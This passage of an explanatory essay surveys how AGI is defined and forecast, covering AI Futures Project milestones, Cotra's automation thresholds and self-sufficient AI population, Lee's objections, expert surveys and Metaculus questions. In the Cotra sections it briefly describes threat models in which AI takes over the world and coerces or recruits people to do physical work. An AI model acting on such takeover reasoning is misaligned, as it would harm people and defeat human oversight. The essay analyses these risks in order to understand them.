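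| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Is ahead of the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person is ahead of the median researcher | The same gap, measured in standard deviations |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Matches or beats the leading specialists at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, can fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
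| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | Can do 95% of those jobs at that level |

The tests place a hypothetical system in the present day, so the list of jobs doesn't change as machines take them over. To limit cost, they also cap computing power. An AC may use 5% of the company's computing power for coding, and a SAR may use 1% for research decisions. A TED-AI must be able to do any tenth of the jobs with half of the AI computing power in the US, but it doesn't have to do all of them at once.

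The first two tests are easier to pass than the definitions suggest, because an AI can pass them while human workers are still useful. Suppose a company's coders produce 100 units of work without AI and 300 with it, while AI alone produces 100. The AI passes the AC test because it matches the coders working without AI, but the company would lose two-thirds of its output if it fired them. The same applies to researchers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a SAR as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best researchers without AI. A company could pass that point and still do better by keeping some people.

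A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that no company faces such a choice. A company that gave up either its coders or its AI would probably fall behind and fail, so trying both wouldn't settle whether an AC had arrived. One of the forecasters accepted the criticism but said all the alternatives they had considered seemed worse. Another reader complained that "virtually all" is meaningless without a number. The test of 95% of remote jobs has one, at least for tasks that somebody is paid to do remotely.

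### Doubling the gap

Suppose the median professional in a field scores 50 and the best person in the world scores 80. The gap is 30 points, so under the rule for superintelligence, an AI has to beat the best person by twice that, or 60 points, and score 140.

Most abilities have no natural score, so the AI Futures Project uses standard deviations. It imagines comparing the AI with an endless supply of people, as if one could recruit them from parallel Earths, and asks what fraction of them the AI would beat. It then finds the point on a bell curve with that fraction below it. If s is the number of standard deviations between that point and the median, the rule is:

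s(AI) − s(best human) = 2 × (s(best human) − s(median human))

The median human is at zero, so the AI's s has to be three times the best human's.

A SIAR has to meet the same rule, but it is compared with the company's own researchers, so the threshold depends heavily on the company's size. The best of 100 researchers is about 2.3 standard deviations above the median. A SIAR would have to be at 7.0, a level that about one researcher in 700 billion would reach. In a company with 1,000 researchers of the same general quality, the best is at about 3.1, so a SIAR would have to be at 9.3, or one in 10²⁰. The same system could therefore be a SIAR at the smaller company but not at the larger one.

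The group reduces this problem for ASI by imagining that everyone who took the SATs, the American university entrance tests, had trained for the job in question. That makes the pool of people equally large for every profession. Nobody could check whether a system had reached one in 10²⁰, though, since no such people exist to compare it with. In practice, the rule mainly excludes a weaker meaning of superintelligence that would include a system only slightly better than the best human at everything.

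### Forecasts from December 2025 to November 2026

In December 2025, the group's forecasters expected even the first milestone to take several years. Eli Lifland's median for an AC was 2032, with a 10% chance of one arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of it arriving after 2085. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was late 2029, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland gave ASI a 30% chance of arriving within a year of the AC and a 60% chance of arriving within three.

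Their model started from METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. It allowed for AI speeding up research and for slower growth in computing power and staff. It predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model for *AI 2027*, mostly because it assumed less help from AI before that point.

Progress after an AC depends heavily on whether each improvement makes the next one quicker. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling of the speed-up from AI took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling took a year, the first five would take less than three years, and all later doublings combined would take only another seven months. With Lifland's median settings in the new model, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if research taste were the only thing improving. Five doublings would then take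 more than seven years, again if the first took a year. Lifland was very unsure which pattern was right, and doublings got faster in 38% of his simulations. Growth in computing power would speed up progress in either case.

By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for an AC to mid-2028, and Lifland's forecast had moved by a similar amount. They still disagreed about the time horizon an AC would need at an 80% success rate. Kokotajlo's median guess was one year, and Lifland's was 125 years. Putting Lifland's figure into Kokotajlo's version of the model delayed the AC by 14 months. The difference of about seven doublings would have taken more than two years at the four-month pace Kokotajlo favoured, but his model assumes that doublings speed up. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon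 corresponds to an AC. They began also using AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up those companies' engineers.

The largest change came in November, after METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

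They now all think that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also put the chance of a TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They used several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive:

| Method | Predicted date for a SAR |
|---|---|
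| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on an index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Run the original model, but keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

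Several of the methods rely on information about Anthropic, so the closeness of their dates is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. The last method gives a later date if the runs must also match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they had not worked out why their original model was wrong.

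Anthropic's safety policy sets its own threshold for this kind of acceleration. It calls progress "dramatically accelerated" when it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI's contribution could plausibly be the reason. The company said in its filing to go public that it might be about to meet this condition. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's report as evidence that Anthropic had already met it. The threshold is a rate of progress, so applying it doesn't require deciding whether any particular model is AGI.

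Karthik Tadepalli largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier article but later came to doubt that AI explained so much of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that computing power for experiments probably explains about as much as AI does. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. If Anthropic had doubled its experimental computing power relative to the trend, that alone could have made progress about 1.24 times as fast.

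Tadepalli also doubts the staff's own estimates of the speed-up, which had reached 12 times by October in informal polls at Anthropic. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that the company would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep using the best models. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to working 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%.

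That last comparison probably understates AI's contribution, because OpenAI's researchers were choosing between its best models and GPT-5.2, which was already useful. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be higher. But the difference between 1.3 and 12 shows how little anyone knows about the quantity that the new forecasts largely depend on. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a SAR in 2027 a little less than even odds and agrees that the forecasters were right to move their dates forward.

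### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

The AI Futures Project's tests for coding and research involve imagining a company without its people. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra applies the same idea to any sector of the economy and defines three thresholds:

- **Adequacy:** machines can produce something in the sector without any people.
- **Parity:** losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people would.
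- **Supremacy:** removing the people would increase output.

Suppose that people and machines together produce 100 units in some sector, and that people without machines could produce 5. The thresholds then depend on what the machines could produce alone:

| Machines alone | Loss from removing people | Loss from removing machines | Highest threshold reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95 | None |
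| 1 | 99 | 95 | Adequacy |
| 10 | 90 | 95 | Parity |
| 110 | −10 (a gain) | 95 | Supremacy |

The first row resembles farming today. Cotra thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90% if farmers gave up their machines. But if nobody farmed, the machines would stand idle and output would fall to zero. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines each make the other more productive.

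As the third row shows, machines at parity may still be far from able to replace people. Machines reach parity once they can produce more on their own than people can on theirs, and here that takes only a little more than 5 units. Removing the people then would still cut output by almost 95%. The AC test is essentially a parity test for coding, so a company could have an AC and still badly need its coders.

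Earlier, Cotra had defined full automation of AI research as the point where firing a leading company's technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%. She describes this as somewhat better than parity. In the table's sector, it would be far beyond parity, because the machines alone would have to produce more than 75 units. Her threshold is close to parity only if people could still do most of the work without machines.

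Cotra illustrates supremacy with chess. A person working with a chess program can draw against the program by accepting all its suggestions, but contributes nothing. Anyone who wanted to win as many games as possible for a given amount of money would therefore leave the person out. Whether AI has supremacy in other sectors also depends on the cost of employing people.

Cotra applies the thresholds to two sectors that she expects to set the pace for the rest. One is AI research. The other is AI production, which covers chip factories, the companies that equip them, power stations and everything else needed to make and run AI. This gives six milestones:

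| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AI agents alone could make some progress, however slowly | AI and robots alone could produce some working AI hardware and the power to run it |
| Parity | Losing the AI would slow research more than losing the people | Losing the AI and robots would reduce production more than losing the people |
| Supremacy | Research would go faster without people | Production would rise without people |

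When Cotra set out these milestones, she thought AI had probably not yet reached adequacy in research. She expected agents working without people to get stuck within weeks, but said it wouldn't shock her if tens of thousands of them could slowly make progress over several years. This would be hard to test, because no company would hand its research to AI that was only just adequate. Cotra expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year, because AI at parity would be doing the work of millions of researchers.

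She expects the resulting systems to learn new skills from far less data, including skills for controlling robots and making chips. The three production milestones would then depend mostly on building enough robots and deploying AI widely enough. By the time AI reached supremacy in production, human help would be useless for almost every physical goal with a measurable result, from mining ore to launching a rocket. Countries would depend on fully automated armies, and AI systems would be able to take over the world easily.

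### A self-sufficient AI population

In January 2026, Cotra proposed the self-sufficient AI population as a clearer alternative to AGI, a milestone that AI could reach well before supremacy in production. In Planned Obsolescence, she defines such a population as a group of AI systems, with their chips, robots and power supply, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had suggested a similar definition of AGI the year before.

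The systems would first have to keep themselves running by maintaining the buildings, the power grid and the robots that do the maintenance. They could run some extra copies of themselves by writing more efficient software, but would eventually need more hardware. That might involve mining quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips and building power stations. In the long run, they would have to find substitutes for materials that ran out and protect themselves from dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

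This requires more than adequacy in AI production, because hardware wears out. If an AI population ran on a million chips and a fifth of them failed each year, robots that could make 50,000 chips a year would be adequate, but the population would still shrink. It could grow only if the robots made more than 200,000 a year.

Unlike most definitions of AGI, Cotra's depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. AI might be clever enough to run every power station while people still ran them. If everyone then died, the AI might not be able to build the necessary robots before the power failed. Cotra considers this dependence an advantage, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their operations as soon as they can. Anyone who doubts that disagrees with her about the future, and a definition based only on ability would hide that disagreement.

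The threshold is also relevant to the danger Cotra studies, which is AI taking over the world. AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also end its own existence. However, AI could take control without killing everyone and force or persuade people to do the physical work, so Cotra warns against waiting for this milestone before taking precautions. The threshold concerns only whether AI could survive without people, regardless of whether it has any drive to preserve itself.

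Cotra thought in January that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. She expected many people who say AGI is already here to find this forecast absurd, which is a good reason to state it separately from claims about AGI.

### Lee's case against the ten-year forecast

Cotra debated the forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* for Asterisk magazine. Lee gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10% to 20%.

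Lee's main reason is that robots have repeatedly spread more slowly than he expected. Six years earlier, he had watched small wheeled robots deliver lunches at George Mason University and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. The robots already worked well, and the company behind them has grown a lot since, but they are still not everywhere. He suspects maintenance costs and low profits held them back. Waymo's cars can now drive themselves, but the company will need years to build enough to replace most taxis.

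Lee also doesn't think any robot on sale comes close to matching human hands, which have many touch sensors and can make very precise movements. He adds that humanoid robots break down, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal many of its own injuries. Cotra thinks the robots' minds limit them more than their bodies do. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots much more useful.

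Repairs matter even more when robots have to maintain themselves. Suppose a robot works for 40 hours before it breaks, and fixing it takes 30 hours of other robots' work. Three-quarters of all the robots' work would then go into repairs. If a repair took more than 40 hours, the robots could not keep up with their own breakdowns, however many robots there were. Lee's concern about repairs is therefore partly about whether self-sufficiency is possible at all.

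If they were reliable enough, the forecast would depend mostly on how many robots an AI population needs. Cotra says companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year. If production started at 10,000 a year and doubled every year, the total would pass 5 million in the ninth year, 100 million in the fourteenth and 1 billion in the seventeenth. Cotra speaks of millions of robots, which would fit her ten-year forecast. Lee has in mind 100 million to a billion, and expects building them to take 10 to 20 years once somebody has a prototype with all the necessary abilities. He doesn't think anyone has one yet.

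Lee also expects companies to prefer specialised robots, which are cheaper and more durable, and to keep people for the remaining 1% to 5% of the work. This could be very profitable and still leave AI dependent on people. Cotra guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of humans. If it needed 20 million and machines took over 99% of their work, the remaining 1% would still employ 200,000 people full-time. The actual number would be higher because the work is spread across many places. A Chilean mine, for example, would need somebody in Chile even if that person had only an hour of work a day.

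Cotra suggested tracking this number as a weaker milestone. She thought that a few thousand unskilled people, wearing cameras and taking instructions through earpieces, might eventually be enough if there were also millions of robots. Lee thought a society run by AI in this way would need far more people, perhaps tens of millions, but could be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything. The number matters for safety because AI could more easily coerce or recruit a few hundred people than a few million.

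Lee's other main argument concerns tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing. AI that had read every textbook might be in the same position.

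Cotra replied that companies will train AI to do those workers' jobs because it is profitable, so the AI will have learned much of what they know before it has to manage without them. She also expects AI to get better at working things out by trial and error. Her first argument is convincing for chip factories, which can't keep up with demand. It is weaker for suppliers further up the supply chain, such as a company that makes one cheap chemical, where automation would save little money. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do those jobs, so her forecast still depends on the kind of robot that Lee doubts.

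AI may also be able to sustain itself without robots. Cotra thinks that superintelligent systems in a data centre could direct laboratory work and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agrees that sufficiently clever AI would probably find some way to become self-sufficient, but thinks it could take decades. Evidence about robots can't settle this part of the disagreement. For the rest, they largely agree on what evidence to watch, including the number of humanoid robots and how good their hands are. Lee would also look at how much the robots cost and how easy they are to repair.

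### Whether self-improvement needs generality

A self-sufficient population would need a very wide range of physical skills, but self-improvement may need much less. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, places self-improving AI two levels below AGI. The scale takes its name from the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by how much energy they could use. It scores ten properties, including planning, memory and generality, and combines them into an index between 0 and 1. The levels from 2 to 4 have these conditions, among others:

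| Level | Self-improvement | Minimum generality |
|---|---|---|
| 2: Self-improving AI | Improves for at least seven days in a row in at least one field | 0.3 |
| 3: "Baby AGI" | Improves at a set rate in several fields, and finds and installs at least one new kind of tool that makes it better | 0.5 |
| 4: Full AGI | Keeps improving at that rate across fields | 0.9, and as good as human professionals in every family of tasks |

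Chojecki measures self-improvement by dividing the gain in the index by the resources the system spends. A system that goes from 0.50 to 0.53 for $10,000 gains 0.003 per $1,000. One that goes from 0.50 to 0.54 for $100,000 gains more in total but only 0.0004 per $1,000, so it is less efficient. A change also earns credit only if the system outscores an unchanged copy of itself. In Chojecki's example, an AI adds a new way of indexing information and its score rises from 0.78 to 0.84, while the copy's score rises to 0.80 on the same tests, so Chojecki credits the change with 0.04 of the 0.06 gain.

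A level 2 system must also keep at least 80% of its performance for a week, without human repairs, while testers change the websites and software it uses. But level 2 sets no minimum rate of improvement. A system that started at 0.50 could gain 0.10 in its first round of changes, 0.05 in its second, 0.025 in its third and so on, improving forever without ever getting past 0.70. Chojecki also proves that a level 3 system can become superintelligent, but the proof assumes that the system improves fast enough.

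Chojecki's standard for self-improvement is much lower than the AI Futures Project's. An AI that reorganises its own notes may qualify on Chojecki's scale, whereas a SAR has to do the research that produces new models. Neither approach requires a system to match human professionals at law or medicine before it can improve itself, and the AI Futures Project doesn't require a SAR to be good at anything outside AI research.

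That seems right in principle, since AI research is one profession among many. Much of it is writing code and running experiments on computers, which AI can do without a body. But a SAR would need a much broader range of abilities than a chess program. It would have to read papers, plan long projects, notice misleading results and judge which ideas are worth testing. It would know about only one subject but would need many of the mental abilities on Google DeepMind's list, and a person with those abilities could usually learn another profession.

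Researchers and commentators disagree about whether a SAR could quickly do the same. Mowshowitz writes that a SAR "can narrowly take over AI research", but expects it to build systems that can do everything else soon afterwards. Tadepalli replies that people with longer forecasts doubt this step most, and that METR's report on Anthropic provides no evidence about it. Progress in other fields may depend on collecting data from outside the company, and AI may be hard to train on work whose quality is difficult to judge. The AI Futures Project calls its own conversion from research ability to general ability very rough.

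Mowshowitz's view is more plausible for fields like mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and a SAR could produce its own training problems. To build an AI nurse, a SAR would need information about what happens on hospital wards, and most of that is not in any data set. Cotra expects automated research to produce AI that learns from far less data. That would shorten the delay, but the AI would still need access to some wards. If these obstacles are serious, AI could take over AI research years before it can do most other jobs.

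## Whether to keep the word, and how much the wording changes forecasts

If AI could take over AI research years before it can do most other jobs, a forecast that "AGI" will arrive in a given year means little until the forecaster names a threshold. Even then, the forecast can depend heavily on how the threshold is worded. In a large survey of AI researchers, the forecast dates for two carefully defined thresholds that seem to describe almost the same event were 69 years apart.

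### Tasks and occupations

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. They asked 1,714 of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked another 774 the same question about every occupation. They told both groups to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

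Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three estimates to show how the chance rises over time. The average of these curves reaches 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. This gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation could be left.

The gap also appeared in the first survey of the series. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 researchers took part and that those asked about occupations gave a date 122 years away.

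| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the others may have allowed for disasters. The people asked about occupations also had more reason to think of hard cases, because they first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just said that machines won't replace surgeons until 2090 can't consistently say that machines will replace everyone by 2047, but someone asked about "every task" may never think of surgery. This difference probably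 explains much of the gap.

Another suggestion is that people pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not about tasks. The answers about the last occupation do little to support this, since the most common category was computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences and then healthcare.

People may also have assumed that an occupation is automated only once employers have replaced the workers, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. Even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, makes this mistake when it describes the occupations question as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability.

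The format of a question also changes forecasts, even when the definition stays the same. Half the people asked about tasks named the years by which the milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the chance of reaching it within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. A later reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled the questions about tasks and occupations. Its median expert gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That range summarises what the researchers believed more fairly than either 2047 or 2116.

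These dates come from an October 2023 survey, to which only 15% of the researchers with working email addresses responded (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). The date for tasks was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, so it has probably moved again. Grace wrote in July 2025 that the results of a 2024 survey should be out soon (reply to AlexChalk, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, 2025), but they don't appear to have come out.

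### A newer panel with a stricter definition

The most recent large panel defined AGI much more carefully. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) about a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
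- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The definition also fixes the standard at how well people performed in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The superforecasters also gave 80%. If that happens, the median year for it is 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

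The experts' answers imply that the overall chance of AGI reaches 50% in about 2057, rather than 2050. They gave a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065 if AGI does arrive, but also a 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%, which is halfway between those two figures. This conversion is rough because it combines medians of separate answers. A footnote in the same article also summarises AGI as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

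A 2025 question to the same panel had a more serious problem. As titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the institute asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the scenario that best matched AI progress. But it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of that scenario. Someone who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, should answer the institute's question with 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.

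The institute corrected its report, but nobody knows which question the experts thought they were answering, and at least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question. The institute asks respondents to predict what the panel will say because it can later score those predictions for accuracy. In the 2026 question about AGI, respondents also predict what the panel will agree on, though they at least give a probability.

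Better wording would not remove all the disagreement. The AI Futures Project's forecasters put the chance of a TED-AI, their threshold just below superintelligence, at 35% to 65% before 2028. That threshold requires at least as much ability as the panel's, yet the panel's figures imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The panel also set conditions on cost and commercial release and answered six months earlier, which explains a little of the gap, but most of it must come from disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Sarma and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about forecasts in general, having found that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often disagree widely.

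Recent AI progress gives some reason to doubt the slower forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The median expert on the 2026 panel, for example, expected the longest task that AI could complete 80% of the time, on METR's measure, to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported a model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Forecasters who underestimate progress over 18 months could still be right about 2050.

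### Metaculus's two questions

The forecasting site Metaculus lists tests that a single system must pass, rather than asking people whether AGI has arrived. Its weaker question is about "weakly general AI", and Metaculus (2023) says a typical college-educated person could easily pass all the tests. In the stronger question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), each test only has to be one that some people could pass.

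| | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% at working out what pronouns refer to; reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Average 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject |
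| Other computer tasks | Learn to explore every room of an old video game in under 100 hours of play | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Physical work | None | Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions |
| Median forecast in October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |

Fixed tests show when forecasters have changed their minds. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that the median for the stronger question moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. The target stayed essentially the same, so the 22-year shift reflects changed expectations of AI rather than changed definitions.

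Two sites can report different dates even when they use the same tests. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the criteria of the stronger Metaculus question and has shown an expected year of 2036. That figure is an average, so even a small chance of a very late date raises it, whereas Metaculus reports a median.

Fixed tests can miss what people care about. A model could excel at every task in the weaker question and still fail because its training data, drawn from much of the internet, included more than ten SAT exams. A system that could do every desk job would fail the stronger question until someone connected it to a robot that could build the car. The six-year gap between the two medians may therefore reflect expected progress in robotics as much as in general intelligence.

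Having no criteria at all is worse. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) examines the *State of AI Report*, in which the investor Nathan Benaich makes predictions each autumn and scores the previous year's. Of his last ten, he judged two right, five partly right and three wrong. His rule is that a prediction with several conditions has to be scored on all of them, not just the easiest. The last of his nine predictions in October 2026 was "AGI 2027", with no definition, so it has no conditions to score.

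### The case for dropping the term

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s, AI was so far from meeting any of the definitions that their differences didn't matter, and the word was useful for describing something much broader than a spam filter. The best systems now meet some definitions but fall well short of others. One person might use "AGI" to mean OpenAI's 2025 model o3 with tools, another to mean an AI that could run civilisation without people, and a third to mean a conscious, humanlike mind. Toner thinks the word stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general but still below human level in most ways.

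Toner thinks people use the term for two purposes. One is to predict that everything will change at some point. She advises anyone who means this to name the milestone and the change that they expect it to cause:

| Milestone | Why it would matter |
|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | AI could start to improve very quickly |
| AI as adaptable as people | Huge numbers of people could lose their jobs for good |
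| Self-sufficient AI, as Cotra defines it | AI could do without people |
| AI that is conscious or has moral status for another reason | People should treat it very differently |

The other purpose is to say that AI still has a long way to go. Toner suggests "superintelligence" for this, meaning roughly AI far smarter than people in most or all ways. She accepts that the term is also vague, but thinks what it describes is still far enough from today's AI for the term to be useful.

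Her milestones are an improvement because each comes with a reason, so people can check whether a definition captures what worries them. But some are clearer than others. "As adaptable as people" doesn't specify which people, and consciousness is even harder to test for.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI is not a milestone. In their newsletter AI Snake Oil, after the release of o3, they contrasted AGI with the Manhattan Project's atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that a bomb had exploded, and its use changed the world at once. They argue that AGI would be neither obvious nor immediately important, because no level of capability has special significance and technologies such as electricity took decades to spread through the economy.

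They also think every way of defining AGI fails:

- **By its impact**, as in OpenAI's charter. Whether AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether people let it run experiments on patients, so no laboratory test of the system could settle it.
- **By how it works inside**, for instance whether it truly understands cause and effect. This is hard to observe, and systems can pass tests of behaviour without having the hoped-for internals.
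- **By its scores on benchmarks.** Developers then build systems that beat the benchmarks without necessarily being useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that a company's declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses or policymakers. At the time, Microsoft still had a great deal to lose from such a declaration under the AGI clause in its agreement with OpenAI. The two companies have since dropped the clause, which suggests that they also found AGI a poor trigger for contract terms.

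The claim that no threshold matters goes further than the argument supports. The slow spread of technology is a good reason to doubt that AGI would transform hospitals or building sites overnight, but a weaker reason to doubt sudden change in AI research, where a few companies do much of the work and can use their own models immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other bottlenecks there, such as computing power and collecting data from the real world. They admit they could be wrong about self-improvement and recommend early-warning systems for it. They add that AI could reach AGI while far from self-improvement, or the reverse. That is a good argument against using AGI as the warning sign, but it also implies that a more specific threshold could matter.

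In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) focus more on what researchers should aim for. They think a shared word creates an illusion of shared goals and hides political choices behind a seemingly technical term. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines success by economic value, which someone who cares more about science or public health might reject. They also say developers take on "generality debt" when they rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. They list eight things that "general" can mean in machine learning, including handling many tasks, handling unfamiliar data and accepting many kinds of input.

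They want researchers to argue openly about values and pursue several specific goals. They don't object to disagreement itself, since people also disagree usefully about what privacy and fairness mean. Even a perfect definition of AGI wouldn't satisfy them, because a well-defined goal can still be a bad one. If the field does need a single goal, they propose "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is at least as vague as AGI but makes the values explicit.

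In *The Myth of AGI*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender (2025) argue that the term's vagueness is useful to the people selling AGI. In their view, the word evokes enormous power without referring to any particular technology, so it can justify huge investments and excuse inaction on present problems. They cite former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who played down AI's carbon emissions by saying AGI would solve climate change. They also say that promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the US House of Representatives passed. They advise anyone who hears about the promise or threat of AGI to ask what problems the speaker is trying to cover up.

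That is a sensible question to ask of a company raising money, but it only partly explains the vagueness. Goertzel and his friends chose the term when there was little money in it, and university researchers with nothing to sell still can't agree on a definition. Vagueness can also be bad for business, as OpenAI and Microsoft discovered. A speaker's motive for predicting AGI is a reason to check the prediction, but it isn't evidence that the prediction is false.

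### The case for keeping it

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared AGI to the destination of a drive to the San Francisco Bay Area. Two people driving there from New York can travel together for days before they need to discuss whether they are going to Berkeley or San Jose. If the comparison is right, the current arguments about what AGI means are a sign that it is close, not that the word never meant anything.

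Irving's comparison is very similar to Toner's picture of a cloud that looks like a point from far away. Both explain why the word used to work, and Irving's also seems to support Toner's advice, since drivers who have reached the Bay Area need an address. His comparison works best if the possible destinations are close together, like Berkeley and San Jose, which are about an hour apart. If AI that can do its own research soon learns to do everything else, as Mowshowitz expects, the main definitions of AGI might all be met within a couple of years, and it would hardly matter which one people had meant. If Tadepalli is right that other fields could take much longer, someone who plans for "AGI" could be wrong by a decade or more.

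People who defend the term on AI forums do so for a more practical reason. They need a short name for the kind of AI that changes everything, because nobody can restate a full definition in every article and comment. Toner's favourite definition, a joke by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, includes "the thing everyone else is talking about", and people do use shared words roughly that way. More exact terms also tend to include a theory of what the turning point will be. Someone who expects it to be continual learning will define the term that way, and people with other theories won't use it.

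Some defenders of the word also believe that general intelligence is a real and distinct thing rather than a loose collection of skills. If they are right, knowing that a system has it would let us predict that the system will cope with jobs nobody has tested it on. Otherwise, the label adds nothing to a list of what the system can do. Being able to make such predictions would be a better reason to keep the word than convenience, but the uneven abilities of current models give little support so far to the belief that general intelligence is a distinct thing.

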